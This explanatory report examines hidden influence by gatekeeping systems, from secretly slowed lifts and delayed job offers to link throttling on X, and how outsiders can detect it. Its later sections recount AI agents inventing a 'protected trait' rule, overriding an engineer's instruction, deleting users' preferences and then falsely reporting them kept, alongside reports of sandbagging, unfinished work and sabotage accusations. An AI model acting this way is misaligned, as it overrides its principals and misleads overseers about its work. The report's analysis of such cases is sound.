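Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they think it does deeper harm to autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to make choices for their own reasons. A driver who knows that an app is designed to keep him on the road can discount its messages. If he doesn't know, he can't allow for the pressure, and he may mistake the reasons behind the messages for his own. This harm can occur without a bad outcome. If someone's friends secretly arrange for her to drink less, she loses some control over her evening even if she is glad of the result. Causing the harm can still be justified, for example to trick a kidnapper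 into releasing a hostage.

The three philosophers have also defended a broader definition, under which any intentionally hidden influence on a decision is manipulation. Under this definition, manipulation usually exploits a weakness but doesn't have to.

The secret health lift probably isn't manipulation on the narrower definition, because a resident who walks when the lift takes 90 seconds is responding sensibly to a real delay, and it's hard to say what weakness the landlord has exploited. It is manipulation on the broader definition, because residents assume that a lift comes as fast as it can and the landlord is relying on them not to question that. The same is true of the profit lift, since neither definition mentions the landlord's motive. The signposted lift isn't manipulation on either definition because nothing is hidden, and nor is the faulty lift, because nobody is concealing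 the fault.

### No schedule is neutral

A gatekeeping system has to deliver things at some time and in some order, and any order can affect what people choose. If undisclosed control of timing or order is manipulation, then a website that lists plumbers alphabetically without saying why would seem to be manipulating its visitors in favour of firms whose names come early in the alphabet.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it applies only when the operator intends the influence. The lift must run at some speed, but we can ask whether the landlord would have chosen this speed if it had no effect on who took the stairs. The website would probably list names alphabetically anyway, because that makes them easy to find. The landlord of the secret health lift would have had no reason to change the software. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering relies on the same kind of comparison.

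This test is less decisive when an operator has several reasons for a schedule. In the profit lift example, the landlord saves a little electricity by running the motor more gently, even if nobody takes the stairs, and saves more if people do. She might have slowed the lift somewhat for the first saving alone. In that case, only the rest of the delay depends on moving people to the stairs.

We can also criticise a schedule even if no schedule is neutral. Delivering both job offers at 9:00 affects what the jobseeker chooses, but he would pick that schedule if asked, whereas he would object to waiting until 16:30 for the better offer. The operator has to choose a schedule, so it is reasonable to expect it to justify its choice.

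### Systems without intentions

The view that manipulation requires someone to intend the hidden influence causes a problem for systems that learn. The reminder app could tire its users without anyone at the company wanting or knowing it. On this view, the app is no more manipulative than the faulty lift.

One reply is to judge operators by what they do after discovering the influence. Suppose the landlord discovers the worn part, notices that her electricity bill has fallen, and cancels the repair without telling anyone. She is now keeping the lift faulty for profit, although nothing in the machinery has changed. In the same way, a company that learns why its night reminders work and keeps sending them has adopted the influence. But on this view, an operator who never investigates never becomes a manipulator. To blame that operator, we would have to hold operators responsible for failing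 to check, which is a charge of negligence.

Another reply is to drop the requirement and call a system manipulative if its training favoured a behaviour because the behaviour changed people. The reminder app would then count as manipulative, because training kept the night reminders because tired people click more. The faulty lift would not, since the part wore down for reasons unrelated to whether residents would take the stairs. But "manipulative" would then describe how a system works, without implying that anyone has done wrong. That may be enough for an engineer deciding what to fix, though a court deciding whom to punish would need more.

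### Pressure in the open

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, deny that manipulation has to be hidden. They propose that it is enough to undermine someone's decision-making power in order to change their behaviour, for instance by preying on their emotions or cognitive biases. This power is a person's ability to choose among their options in ways that advance their goals, given what they believe. Many weaknesses affect people just as strongly when they know about them. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave, for example, preys on the user's emotions while hiding very little.

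People can notice a pressure and still underestimate it, which probably describes many viewers who let Netflix start another episode. Those who think manipulation must be hidden leave these people out if they argue that anyone who knows about a pressure also knows what is moving them. On that argument, a person who can't resist a pressure they know about is coerced, and one who could have resisted but didn't simply acted for a bad reason.

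Open manipulation is consistent with the argument from hidden influence, which depends only on hidden exploitation being one kind of manipulation. But because manipulation can be open, an operator can't clear itself of it just by disclosing what it does.

Benn and Lazar's condition doesn't clearly apply to any of the four lifts, since a slow lift doesn't exploit a bias. However, they also think influence can be wrong, whatever we call it, when it conceals a fact that would weaken its effect if people knew. Both secret lifts probably fit this description. A resident who learned the truth would still face a 90-second wait that afternoon, but the residents together could press the landlord to restore the old speed. The signposted lift conceals nothing, and nobody chose to slow the faulty one.

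### Choosing sensibly from what is on offer

The least secure part of the argument is the claim that controlling timing or access exploits a mental weakness. We can test it by imagining a perfect reasoner in the person's place, with the same information but no biases, moods or bad habits. If the steering still works, it didn't depend on a mental weakness.

A perfectly rational jobseeker who has seen only offer A, and has no reason to expect a better one, may well accept it at 11:15, so the assistant's delay works on him as well as on anyone else. But a perfectly rational person wouldn't stay in a chat because a bot sent pleading messages, or watch a fourth episode because stopping took effort. Undisclosed control of timing or access therefore exploits a weakness in only some cases, and the argument's sweeping conclusion doesn't follow from the narrower definition.

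Its defenders could count ignorance as a weakness, but then a shop that doesn't mention a rival's lower price would also be manipulating its customers, and few people would call that manipulation. They could instead use the broader definition, which doesn't require a weakness. The case against the assistant would then depend entirely on the delay being hidden and on whether an operator has a duty to reveal it.

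The delay may also be wrong because it is deceptive. If the assistant's settings page includes a promise to forward mail as it arrives, holding back offer B gives the jobseeker a false belief about what is in his inbox, even though no message contains a false statement. Without such a promise, the case for calling the delay deceptive is weaker, because he is only assuming that nothing is waiting.

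It may also be unfair. Suppose a resident of the eighth floor uses a wheelchair and takes the lift six times a day. An extra 70 seconds each time adds up to 7 minutes a day, or about 43 hours a year. The landlord has not influenced her decisions, since she can't take the stairs, and the sign by the call button explains the delay without shortening it. The same is true of clinic patients in double-booked slots, who wait just as long if they know why. An account of wrongful influence based only on how people decide will miss both cases.

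### Small effects and unaccountable power

Benn and Lazar think the most serious objection to automated influence concerns power. They define automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and to target them with interventions intended to shape their behaviour. They argue that critics of technology companies have concentrated too much on complaints that one person has against another, and too little on complaints about the social structures that many individual interactions create.

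They consider manipulation more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves the person with a much worse option. By these standards most online advertising isn't very serious, because any one advertisement is unlikely to change what a given person does and usually affects only which product they buy. But small effects add up across many people. If an app with 20 million users delays a message and changes one decision in 200, it changes 100,000 decisions, even though almost nobody could show that it changed theirs. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. A shift of that size can decide an election or drive a competitor out of business.

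Benn and Lazar argue that stochastic manipulation, which has only a small chance of working on each person, doesn't gravely wrong the individuals it affects. Suppose a company tries to manipulate 100 people, with a 1% chance of success each time, and succeeds once. The company treated all 100 people the same way, so the 99 failures can't be much less wrong than the success. If the success were as bad as manipulation that was certain to work, each of the 99 unaffected people would have nearly as strong a complaint as someone the company was certain to manipulate. Benn and Lazar find that implausible and conclude that a low chance of success makes even successful manipulation less serious. A critic could instead reject the claim that a failed attempt is almost as bad as a success.

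Benn and Lazar's reason for discounting the individual's complaint applies much less to control of access. Removing or delaying an option can be both likely to influence a person and likely to harm them, so by Benn and Lazar's own standards that person can have a strong complaint. In the invented example of the job offers, nearly every jobseeker loses the better job because of the delay.

Benn and Lazar's objection about power also applies here. They point out that large technology companies can find out how well their influence works while everyone else has to guess, and that users' individual consent does little to justify this. Nobody who clicks "agree" is deciding how a whole city's drivers or patients should be treated. A purchase from a platform's favoured sellers may suit the buyer even as many such purchases together give the platform control of the market. There is no easy remedy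 in their account. Coordinating the companies would take a very powerful central authority, and Benn and Lazar are even less willing to give national governments the same access to people's digital lives.

On this view, the larger problem is that one person can set the terms for everyone in the building without having to answer to them, and the profit lift is a small example. The signposted lift is better because residents know whom to complain to, but the landlord still isn't accountable if they can't make her change anything.

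### Publicity and the watchful person

Thaler and Sunstein expected people to worry about governments that nudge in secret. In their 2008 book, they borrowed a publicity condition from the political philosopher John Rawls. It says that a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. This rules out policies that depend on secrecy, but it doesn't require the government to tell people about a nudge at the moment they choose.

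Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, argues that whether a government announces a policy can't be all that matters. He imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Even if the government announced this, he reports, Thaler and Sunstein would still object because such influence is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". But a government could also announce that it would rearrange food in cafeterias, which Thaler and Sunstein support, so an announcement alone doesn't explain why they accept one policy and reject the other.

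Bovens explains it by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. Type interference transparency means the government tells people which psychological techniques it will use. Token interference transparency means people can recognise each use of a technique. A customer can see that the fruit is at the front of the counter today, but a viewer would need special equipment to see the image of a carrot shown on screen today.

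He suggests that it may be enough if a watchful person could identify each nudge and the intention behind it. He doesn't ask for a billboard beside the fruit, since he thinks these techniques work best when people are unaware of them. He gives a political reason for his standard. A majority may vote for a government that nudges, but the minority who dislike it should be able to identify each attempt, so that citizens can object if the government goes beyond its mandate. Citizens couldn't detect subliminal images, so they would have to trust the government not to use them to advertise itself before the next election.

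The table shows how these conditions and the two definitions of manipulation apply to the lifts.

| Version | Manipulation, if intended hidden influence is enough? | Manipulation, if it must also exploit a weakness? | Could the landlord defend it publicly? | Could a watchful resident recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, for health | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps | No |
| Signposted, for health | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
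| Secret, for profit | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Faulty | No | No | She has made no decision to defend | There is no intention to recognise |

A watchful resident with a stopwatch can find out that the lift takes 90 seconds but not why, because the two secret lifts and the faulty one look the same from the landing. The secret lifts fail Bovens's condition, which requires that people could discover the intention as well as the arrangement.

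The landlord's motive matters for publicity but not for recognition. She might be willing to explain the secret health lift at a residents' meeting, although the resident in the wheelchair would object. She could perhaps defend the profit lift too, if she passed the savings on in lower service charges. Bovens would also want to know what the residents wanted. He finds a nudge less worrying when it helps people do what they prefer on reflection, such as exercise they mean to do but never get round to, than when it moves them towards something they don't think is good for them. A slow lift can do the first for some residents and the second for others.

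Some philosophers value transparency because it seems to help people resist nudges. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. The lift is an example, since a resident who prefers not to climb can just wait, whatever she believes about the cause. But control is another reason to want transparency. According to Schmidt, critics of nudging worry that it is less conspicuous than a tax or a legal requirement, and therefore harder for individuals and voters to control. The resident can wait for the lift every day and still have no control over how fast it runs.

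### Which condition should a gatekeeping system meet?

The publicity condition is a sensible minimum, but it is too weak on its own. Operators apply it to themselves, and a product team can easily convince itself that it would be willing to defend a delay nobody will ask about. The condition also gets much of its force from elections, because citizens who dislike a government's defence can vote that government out. People who depend on a company's software may have no alternative.

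Type transparency corresponds to policy disclosure. This is enough when the system treats everyone the same way all the time, as in Yeung's cafeteria. When treatment varies, policy disclosure leaves people like Bovens's television viewers, who know that someone may be influencing them but can't tell when.

In those cases a gatekeeping system should meet Bovens's condition, at least when the effect on the person could be significant. His argument is stronger here than in his original case, because users of a private service never voted for its methods. The condition is also harder to meet, because anyone who looks can see fruit at the front of a counter, but an offer that hasn't arrived leaves no trace in an inbox. So the operator usually has to reveal the influence itself, through either event disclosure or a record that the person can consult. For a feed that makes hundreds of ranking decisions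 a day, a record would be more practical, since Bovens asks only that watchful people could find out.

Sometimes a legitimate purpose would fail if people could recognize the influence. A bank that holds a payment to check for fraud doesn't want to teach thieves which payments trigger a check. It can still tell the customer that the payment is on hold, without saying what prompted the check, and describe its fraud checks in general terms elsewhere. The customer then knows about the hold and its broad purpose, which is most of what Bovens wants. Thieves also learn something from the notice, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit in Fable 5. An operator that relies on this reason for saying nothing should have to show that the notice itself would do serious damage.

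### Developers' rules for their models

AI companies have written rules on some of these points for their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access Claude models, and it plays a central part in training them. The constitution says that if Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make clear where it is falling short, though it may keep its reasons to itself. The document calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude must not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do, which the constitution calls deceptive sandbagging.

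Claude should tell users when it isn't giving full help, a rule of what this report calls event disclosure. Users who know can then go elsewhere, which they would have no reason to do if they got a weakened answer that seemed plausible.

Anthropic's constitution also limits what operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can make it do. Operators may narrow what Claude helps with, and Claude should generally follow their unusual instructions if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them. But by default Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why. An airline can tell Claude not to discuss the weather, for example, but Claude should then tell a passenger who asks that it can't discuss it. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should not withhold information in a way that damages users' interests, or psychologically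 manipulate users against their own interests, such as by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

Anthropic also says in the constitution that it wants people to return to Claude only because they get something of real value, as they would from a trusted friend, and not because they feel compelled. A companion chatbot that followed this rule could not beg a user to stay just to lengthen the session.

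OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, has a principle against steering users with an agenda. This principle fits the profit lift well but the faulty lift badly. It's unclear how it would apply to a chatbot that has learned from user ratings to encourage the few people who reward it for doing so. Such a chatbot may have no agenda in the ordinary sense, but it steers those people as consistently as if it had one.

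These rules all concern the model's behaviour, but a company can bring about the same result without the model's involvement. Anthropic did so when it secretly weakened Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development. Users received worse answers than the model could produce, with no sign that anything was missing. Under the constitution, Claude should not give such answers. Anthropic says that publishing the constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. That helps when a model breaks a rule by mistake, but a user who compared Fable 5's answers with the document would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

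A business that deploys a model has even more ways to steer people quietly. Suppose a travel site removes hotels that pay no commission from a list before giving it to Claude. Claude can honestly recommend the best hotel on the list, and the customer still never hears about a better one. The site could also hold Claude's reply for a minute while it shows an advertisement, or send some customers to a cheaper model. Claude wouldn't have broken any rule, because it would have no way of knowing what the site had done.

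Anthropic's usage policy binds the businesses themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that a revised version took effect on 12 November 2026. For decisions that affect people's health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, the revised policy requires that a qualified human oversee the decision and that the people affected be told AI is involved. This covers many of the cases where a delay or a missing option would do the most damage. But knowing that AI is involved doesn't tell people what it did. A clinic could inform every patient that AI helps to arrange appointments, and the patient in the double-booked slot would still not know why she was waiting.

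## Why the person affected cannot tell

A patient in a double-booked slot doesn't know how long she would have waited in a different one. She could blame the software, a slow doctor or bad luck, but one visit isn't enough for her to tell which is right. The clinic could find out in an afternoon from its records of thousands of appointments. Almost anyone subject to a gatekeeping system faces the same difficulties, which can lead people to miss hidden influence and also to suspect it where there may be none.

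### One history and no comparison

The effect of a system on a person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, but the person sees only what happened. The jobseeker who accepted offer A at 11:15 at least learns about offer B when it arrives at 16:30. If the assistant had deleted B, the day would have looked the same to him as if no one else had offered him a job.

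Comparing feeds with someone else is of limited help. People expect their feeds to differ, so a post missing from one of them doesn't seem unusual. Asking a chatbot the same question again doesn't reveal much either, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and their answers can differ even when nothing has changed.

Many people don't know that there is anything to compare. In a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, 25 (62.5%) did not know that software selected the posts in their feed. Before the researchers showed them their feed next to an unfiltered version, participants had often assumed that friends whose posts were missing had chosen to exclude them. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the study is better evidence of how people explain missing posts than of how many users were unaware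 of the filtering.

In a larger survey in 2018, 53% of American adults on Facebook told the Pew Research Center that they didn't understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Another larger survey, reported by Gran, Booth and Bucher in 2021, found that about six in ten Norwegians had little or no awareness of algorithms. The three studies used different questions, so they don't form a trend, and all are now old. More people have probably heard of ranking algorithms since, but that awareness has the same limits as a policy disclosure.

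### Innocent explanations

Eslami's participants blamed their friends because that was a reasonable explanation for not seeing a post. Delays and poor results nearly always have a reasonable explanation too. Networks are slow, drivers are busy, and AI models make mistakes.

Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a single bad answer should raise someone's suspicion of a silent limit:

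P(limit | bad) = P(bad | limit) × P(limit) / P(bad)

Suppose a silent limit affects 0.03% of requests, the share of traffic that Fortune (2026) reported for Anthropic's hidden limit in June. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the limit spoils 90% of the answers it affects and that 10% of other answers are bad anyway. Out of a million requests, the limit affects 300 and spoils 270. Of the other 999,700, about 99,970 get a bad answer for ordinary reasons. The limit therefore accounts for only 270 of about 100,240 bad answers, so when someone gets a bad answer, the chance that the limit was responsible is about 0.3%.

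If the limit affects 30% of requests from people like the asker, then out of 1,000 such requests, it affects 300 and makes 270 of the answers bad. Of the 700 unaffected requests, 70 also get bad answers. The chance that a bad answer came from a limited request is 270 out of 340, or about 79%.

In both cases, a bad answer is nine times as likely with the limit as without it, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a limit by nine. But the cases differ in how common the limit was to begin with, which the asker usually can't know. Even a published average can mislead. The 0.03% that Anthropic announced in June was compatible with a rate of about three in ten for the organisations most affected.

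Repeated failures can be weaker evidence of a limit than they seem, because ordinary mistakes cluster on hard tasks. If the limit covers a whole conversation and ordinary mistakes were independent, four bad answers in a row would raise the chance of a limit from 0.3% to about 66%. But on a task where the model fails 60% of the time anyway, a bad answer is only one and a half times as likely with the limit as without it, and four in a row leave the chance at about 0.15%. People who work on difficult problems will see the longest runs of failures whether or not anyone is limiting them.

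### A few cases against millions

A person could keep a record and check whether bad answers have become more common. The standard calculation for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of cases needed in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (the "5% level"). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real ("80% power"). To tell a 12% rate of bad answers from a 10% rate, the calculation is

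7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0900) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

in each group. Because the difference is squared, small changes are expensive to find, and telling 11% from 10% would take almost four times as many cases.

Someone who makes 20 requests a day would need more than a year to collect two groups of 3,800, while a company that handles a million requests a day collects them in about 11 minutes. The company can also assign versions of the service at random. A user can usually only compare this month with last month, and their own work has probably changed in between.

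A user who compares 50 requests from before a suspected change with 50 from after it could reliably detect only a very large rise in bad answers, from 10% to about 32%. If the rate had risen from 10% to 12%, the user's test would give a significant result about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had changed.

Suppose a million people each run a test like this on a service that hasn't changed. By chance alone, about 25,000 of them will find a statistically significant decline. They will be sincere and have data to show, and they are far more likely than the rest to post about it. Pooling records solves the problem of small samples, since 200 people with 20 cases each have 4,000 between them, but the pooled sample will still be skewed because people with complaints are the most likely to contribute.

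### Claude Code in spring 2026

In spring 2026 many users of Claude Code came to think that Anthropic had weakened it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice*, they first felt that responses were slower, less sharp and sometimes incomplete. A widely shared post of 12 April then claimed that Anthropic had, without telling users, lowered the default for how hard Claude thinks before editing code from "high" to "medium" and hidden its reasoning from the session logs. It also claimed that a director at the chip company AMD had telemetry (automatically recorded usage data) from 7,000 sessions that proved the decline. The poster suspected a shortage of computing power and didn't blame Anthropic for rationing it.

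If those sessions were split evenly before and after the change, each group would have 3,500, which is almost enough to detect a shift of two percentage points. Hardly any individual user has that much data, though the post is a second-hand account of it. But even a large before-and-after comparison can show that something got worse without showing why.

Other evidence was weaker than it looked. According to the technology site TechDefused, the testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving it from second place to tenth. But Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and said that performance on directly comparable tasks had changed only modestly. About 125 tasks in each run would be enough to detect a 15-point drop, but adding more would not have fixed a comparison between two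 different tests.

Anthropic staff disputed that the model had got worse but confirmed some of the changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in a pinned GitHub reply that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and reduced delays. He also said that the default had moved to "adaptive thinking" at medium effort, and that users could type a command to get high effort back. If users had not been told, everyone who kept the new default was limited without knowing it, although they could reverse the change in seconds once they found out. Even if hiding the reasoning changed nothing else, it removed one of the few signs users had of how much thinking the model had done.

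Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that by 24 April Anthropic had acknowledged that a series of engineering mistakes caused the decline. She writes that for weeks before that, the company had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

The users were right that the tool had got worse, and Anthropic's first response was misleading, but that doesn't confirm the theory that the company was deliberately saving computing power. A lower default and an accidental fault can both produce hasty work, and they look the same to users. The episode also shows that an operator with all the data can take weeks to give a correct account, whether because it hasn't looked, has misread what it found or doesn't want to say.

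### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

By November, Anthropic had admitted to the faults in Claude Code and the hidden limit in Fable 5, so developers had reason to think another hidden limit was possible. On 24 November, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the AI developer Pietro Schirano claimed in a post seen by nearly three million people that Claude models would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". Schirano said he had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage", which passed Claude's work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead.

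Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse posted pictures from two image generators he had trained on his own pixel art. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that the generator built with Claude was still producing broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions, slowed the training and withheld high-resolution examples from the model, although all the tests had passed. He later said Neon had examined his other projects and found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". He also said removing Claude's changes made one of the models run 1.6 times faster.

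These accounts come from the accusers, and nobody independent had verified them. The pictures compare one project with another, so they can't show whether the difference came from sabotage, an ordinary programming error, or Neon being better at this job. To blame sabotage, we would need to know how the generator would have turned out if Claude had tried its best.

The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the AI matchmaking company Keeper. He had Neon check Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had intentionally sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski then published four redacted exhibits and a timeline. An engineer had compiled the timeline from work logs, Slack messages and the code's history, and Neon had summarised it.

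According to the timeline, on 20 October Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference about looks unless doing so made the matching less accurate, and Claude agreed. About an hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Another helper soon added skin tone. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent then advised that a human should decide, but the agent correcting the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". In November Claude drafted a message to the head of machine learning saying that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled no longer had any usable preferences about looks.

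Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also discarded unrelated preferences, so a member who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well. If this is accurate, the members had even less chance of noticing than Keeper did, because each would have seen a list of possible matches with nothing to show that the software had ignored some of what they had asked for.

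A step-by-step record like this is much better evidence than a pair of pictures. It suggests that Claude's agents overrode an instruction and that Claude gave its users false assurances about it. It doesn't show that Anthropic wanted this, or that the agents were trying to damage the product. The same rule also discarded preferences about features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, so it looks more like a crude filter than a deliberate attack.

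Neon's verdict adds little evidence. Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Most large programs contain mistakes and odd decisions, and an AI model told to look for sabotage may describe them as sabotage. The verdict would mean more if we knew how often Neon reports sabotage in code that Claude never touched.

Claude's own confessions are even weaker evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports Schirano's complaint that when he confronted Claude, it would admit to a mistake but wouldn't explain it. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, argued on his blog that questioning the model in this way proves nothing, because after a session goes badly it almost always apologises, even when it made the right decision, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which draws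 on reporting by TechCrunch. If an apology is 95% likely after sabotage and 95% likely after an honest attempt, then by Bayes's rule hearing one doesn't change the odds of sabotage.

### Anthropic's denial and the unfinished tasks

Edwin Wee Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He said it sometimes makes mistakes, which other AI agents may spot, but that this isn't sabotage. РБК-Україна reports that he also said Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research as it serves them, and did so only in the first two days of Fable 5. He said some of the critics were relying on that model's outdated system card. He described the training limit in Fable 5.2 as a limit on what the model can do, not an attempt to spoil anyone's work.

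Arbus also attributed some of the complaints to what he called overcaution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes invents rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is able and allowed to do. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, he said Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in models without the latest training changes, such as Opus 5.5.

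Overcaution fits Keeper's account fairly well. A helper agent seems to have invented a rule about protected traits that later agents treated as settled, and the commit that introduced the rule lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author. But overcaution doesn't explain why Claude told people the preferences were still there. It also fits Astropulse's complaint poorly, since he described slow and faulty code, and a model that refuses to go on would more likely leave the code unfinished.

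The denial and the explanation can also both be true. A company can truthfully say that it never trained a model to obstruct people even if the model does obstruct them, just as the reminder app could tire its users without anyone intending it.

Unfinished work was common in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, the model that shares its foundations with Fable 5.2. In tests on open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. iXBT reports that these sessions were of medium difficulty and that, in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions in repeated programming tests, the model left work unfinished that it could have done, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. In later tests, Anthropic found that changing the instructions and the software around the model could make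 it stop early less often.

Those figures make a failed research project weaker evidence of a hidden limit. In the earlier example, the limit affected 30% of the asker's requests and only 10% of ordinary answers were bad, so one bad answer raised the probability of a limit from 30% to 79%. If 63% of ordinary attempts fail, the same bad result raises it to only 38%. However, the 63% may include failures caused by the training limit, which applies to this model too. Arbus's remark about Opus 5.5 suggests that the limit isn't the only cause, but he gave no figures for how often older models stop early.

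An individual developer would have had trouble noticing even the decline in programming. Distinguishing a 13% rate of unfinished work from a 4% rate takes about 150 sessions with each model, and distinguishing 6% from 4% takes nearly 1,900. Anthropic can run that many sessions before a release, but a developer who gets two unfinished jobs in a week can't tell whether the model is worse or whether it happened by chance.

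Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send Anthropic their session identifiers so that the company could look into each case. This could help because Anthropic, unlike the user, can see what its systems did to a particular request. But the user would still have to trust Anthropic's answer.

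## How outsiders test for hidden influence, and where the tests fail

Outsiders can test a system without relying on the operator's answer by making the comparison that a single user lacks. They can send the system two sets of requests that differ in only one respect, or pool the records of many users, and then check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Journalists and academics have run such audits without the operator's permission. The results are clearest when a system treats a whole category of requests the same way.

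### Timing the links on X

X, formerly Twitter, replaces links in posts with short addresses on its own domain, t.co. A click goes first to X's server, which forwards the reader to the site, so X can slow down visits to other companies' websites.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's X* (2023) reports the newspaper's timing tests of links on X, run on 15 August 2023. Links to the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack took about five seconds to open, while links to most other sites, including Fox News, YouTube and the Post itself, took a second or less. X's owner, Elon Musk, had ridiculed or attacked all the companies whose links were slow. X began removing some of the delays within hours of the story's publication, but neither the company nor Musk answered the newspaper's questions.

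A busy network or a slow website can also delay a link. The Markup's *Twitter Is Still Throttling Competitors' Links* (2023) describes a follow-up test that largely ruled these out. Reporters requested up to four links for each site every hour for four days, using computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took 2,544 milliseconds on average, against 39 milliseconds for links to 59 other sites. The delay hardly varied by hour or city. It disappeared when the reporters reached the same sites through Bitly, another link shortener, so the websites weren't causing it. X didn't respond to The Markup either.

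The Markup also released a tool that let readers test any link on X, and their results led to the findings in *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links, Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* (2023). Reporters checked 25 links each to WhatsApp, Messenger and the crowdfunding site Patreon, and found a delay of about 2.5 seconds on all of them except six Messenger links. They couldn't explain the exceptions. Every new Patreon link they created was slow, but dozens of older ones were not, so anyone who tested only those older links would have concluded that X treated Patreon normally.

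These measurements are strong evidence that X delayed certain links, but they don't show how many readers gave up. A person familiar with the New York Times's operations told the Post that traffic from X had fallen since the delays began, though the drop could have had other causes. Some of those affected hadn't noticed the delays. The producer of one call-in show, which earned nearly $30,000 a month through Patreon, learned about the delay from The Markup.

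### Sending the same data in disguise

Internet service providers can throttle some apps, or slow them down, while leaving others alone. Mobile speeds vary so much that one slow video is weak evidence of throttling. Wehe, an app from a team led by researchers at Northeastern University, sends the same data twice, once disguised so that the provider can't tell which app it belongs to, and compares the speeds.

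The team first recorded the data exchanged between a phone and a service such as YouTube. When someone runs a test, the app replays this recording between the phone and Wehe's own server, then replays a copy with every 1 changed to a 0 and every 0 to a 1. Both versions have the same packet sizes and timings, but equipment that searches the data for YouTube's name can find it only in the original. If the network ignores content, both should run at about the same speed.

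Wehe compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the whole range of speeds as well as the average. For any speed *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of measurements at or below *x*. The test finds the largest gap between the two versions:

*K* = max | *F*(*x*, original) − *F*(*x*, disguised) |

Suppose 90% of the original measurements are at or below 1.6 megabits per second, but only 20% of the disguised ones are. The gap at that speed is 70 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce with 100 measurements of each. The app reports a difference to the user only if the gap is statistically significant, the average speeds differ by at least 10%, and a second pair of replays gives the same result.

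Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, analysed 1,045,413 tests by 126,249 users over about a year. They had enough data to judge 144 providers and found throttling at 30 of them, in seven countries. Nearly all of it affected video. The researchers also bought prepaid plans from the four largest US mobile companies, and the throttling they measured in the laboratory matched what users' phones had recorded.

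Some companies say they throttle to keep their networks from overloading at busy times. If that is the reason, throttling should be more common in the daytime. The researchers compared day and night tests for 71 combinations of provider and app and found no difference in 60. Four of the other 11 had too few tests to judge. The remaining seven showed less throttling at busy hours, possibly because the network was then too slow for the limit to show up.

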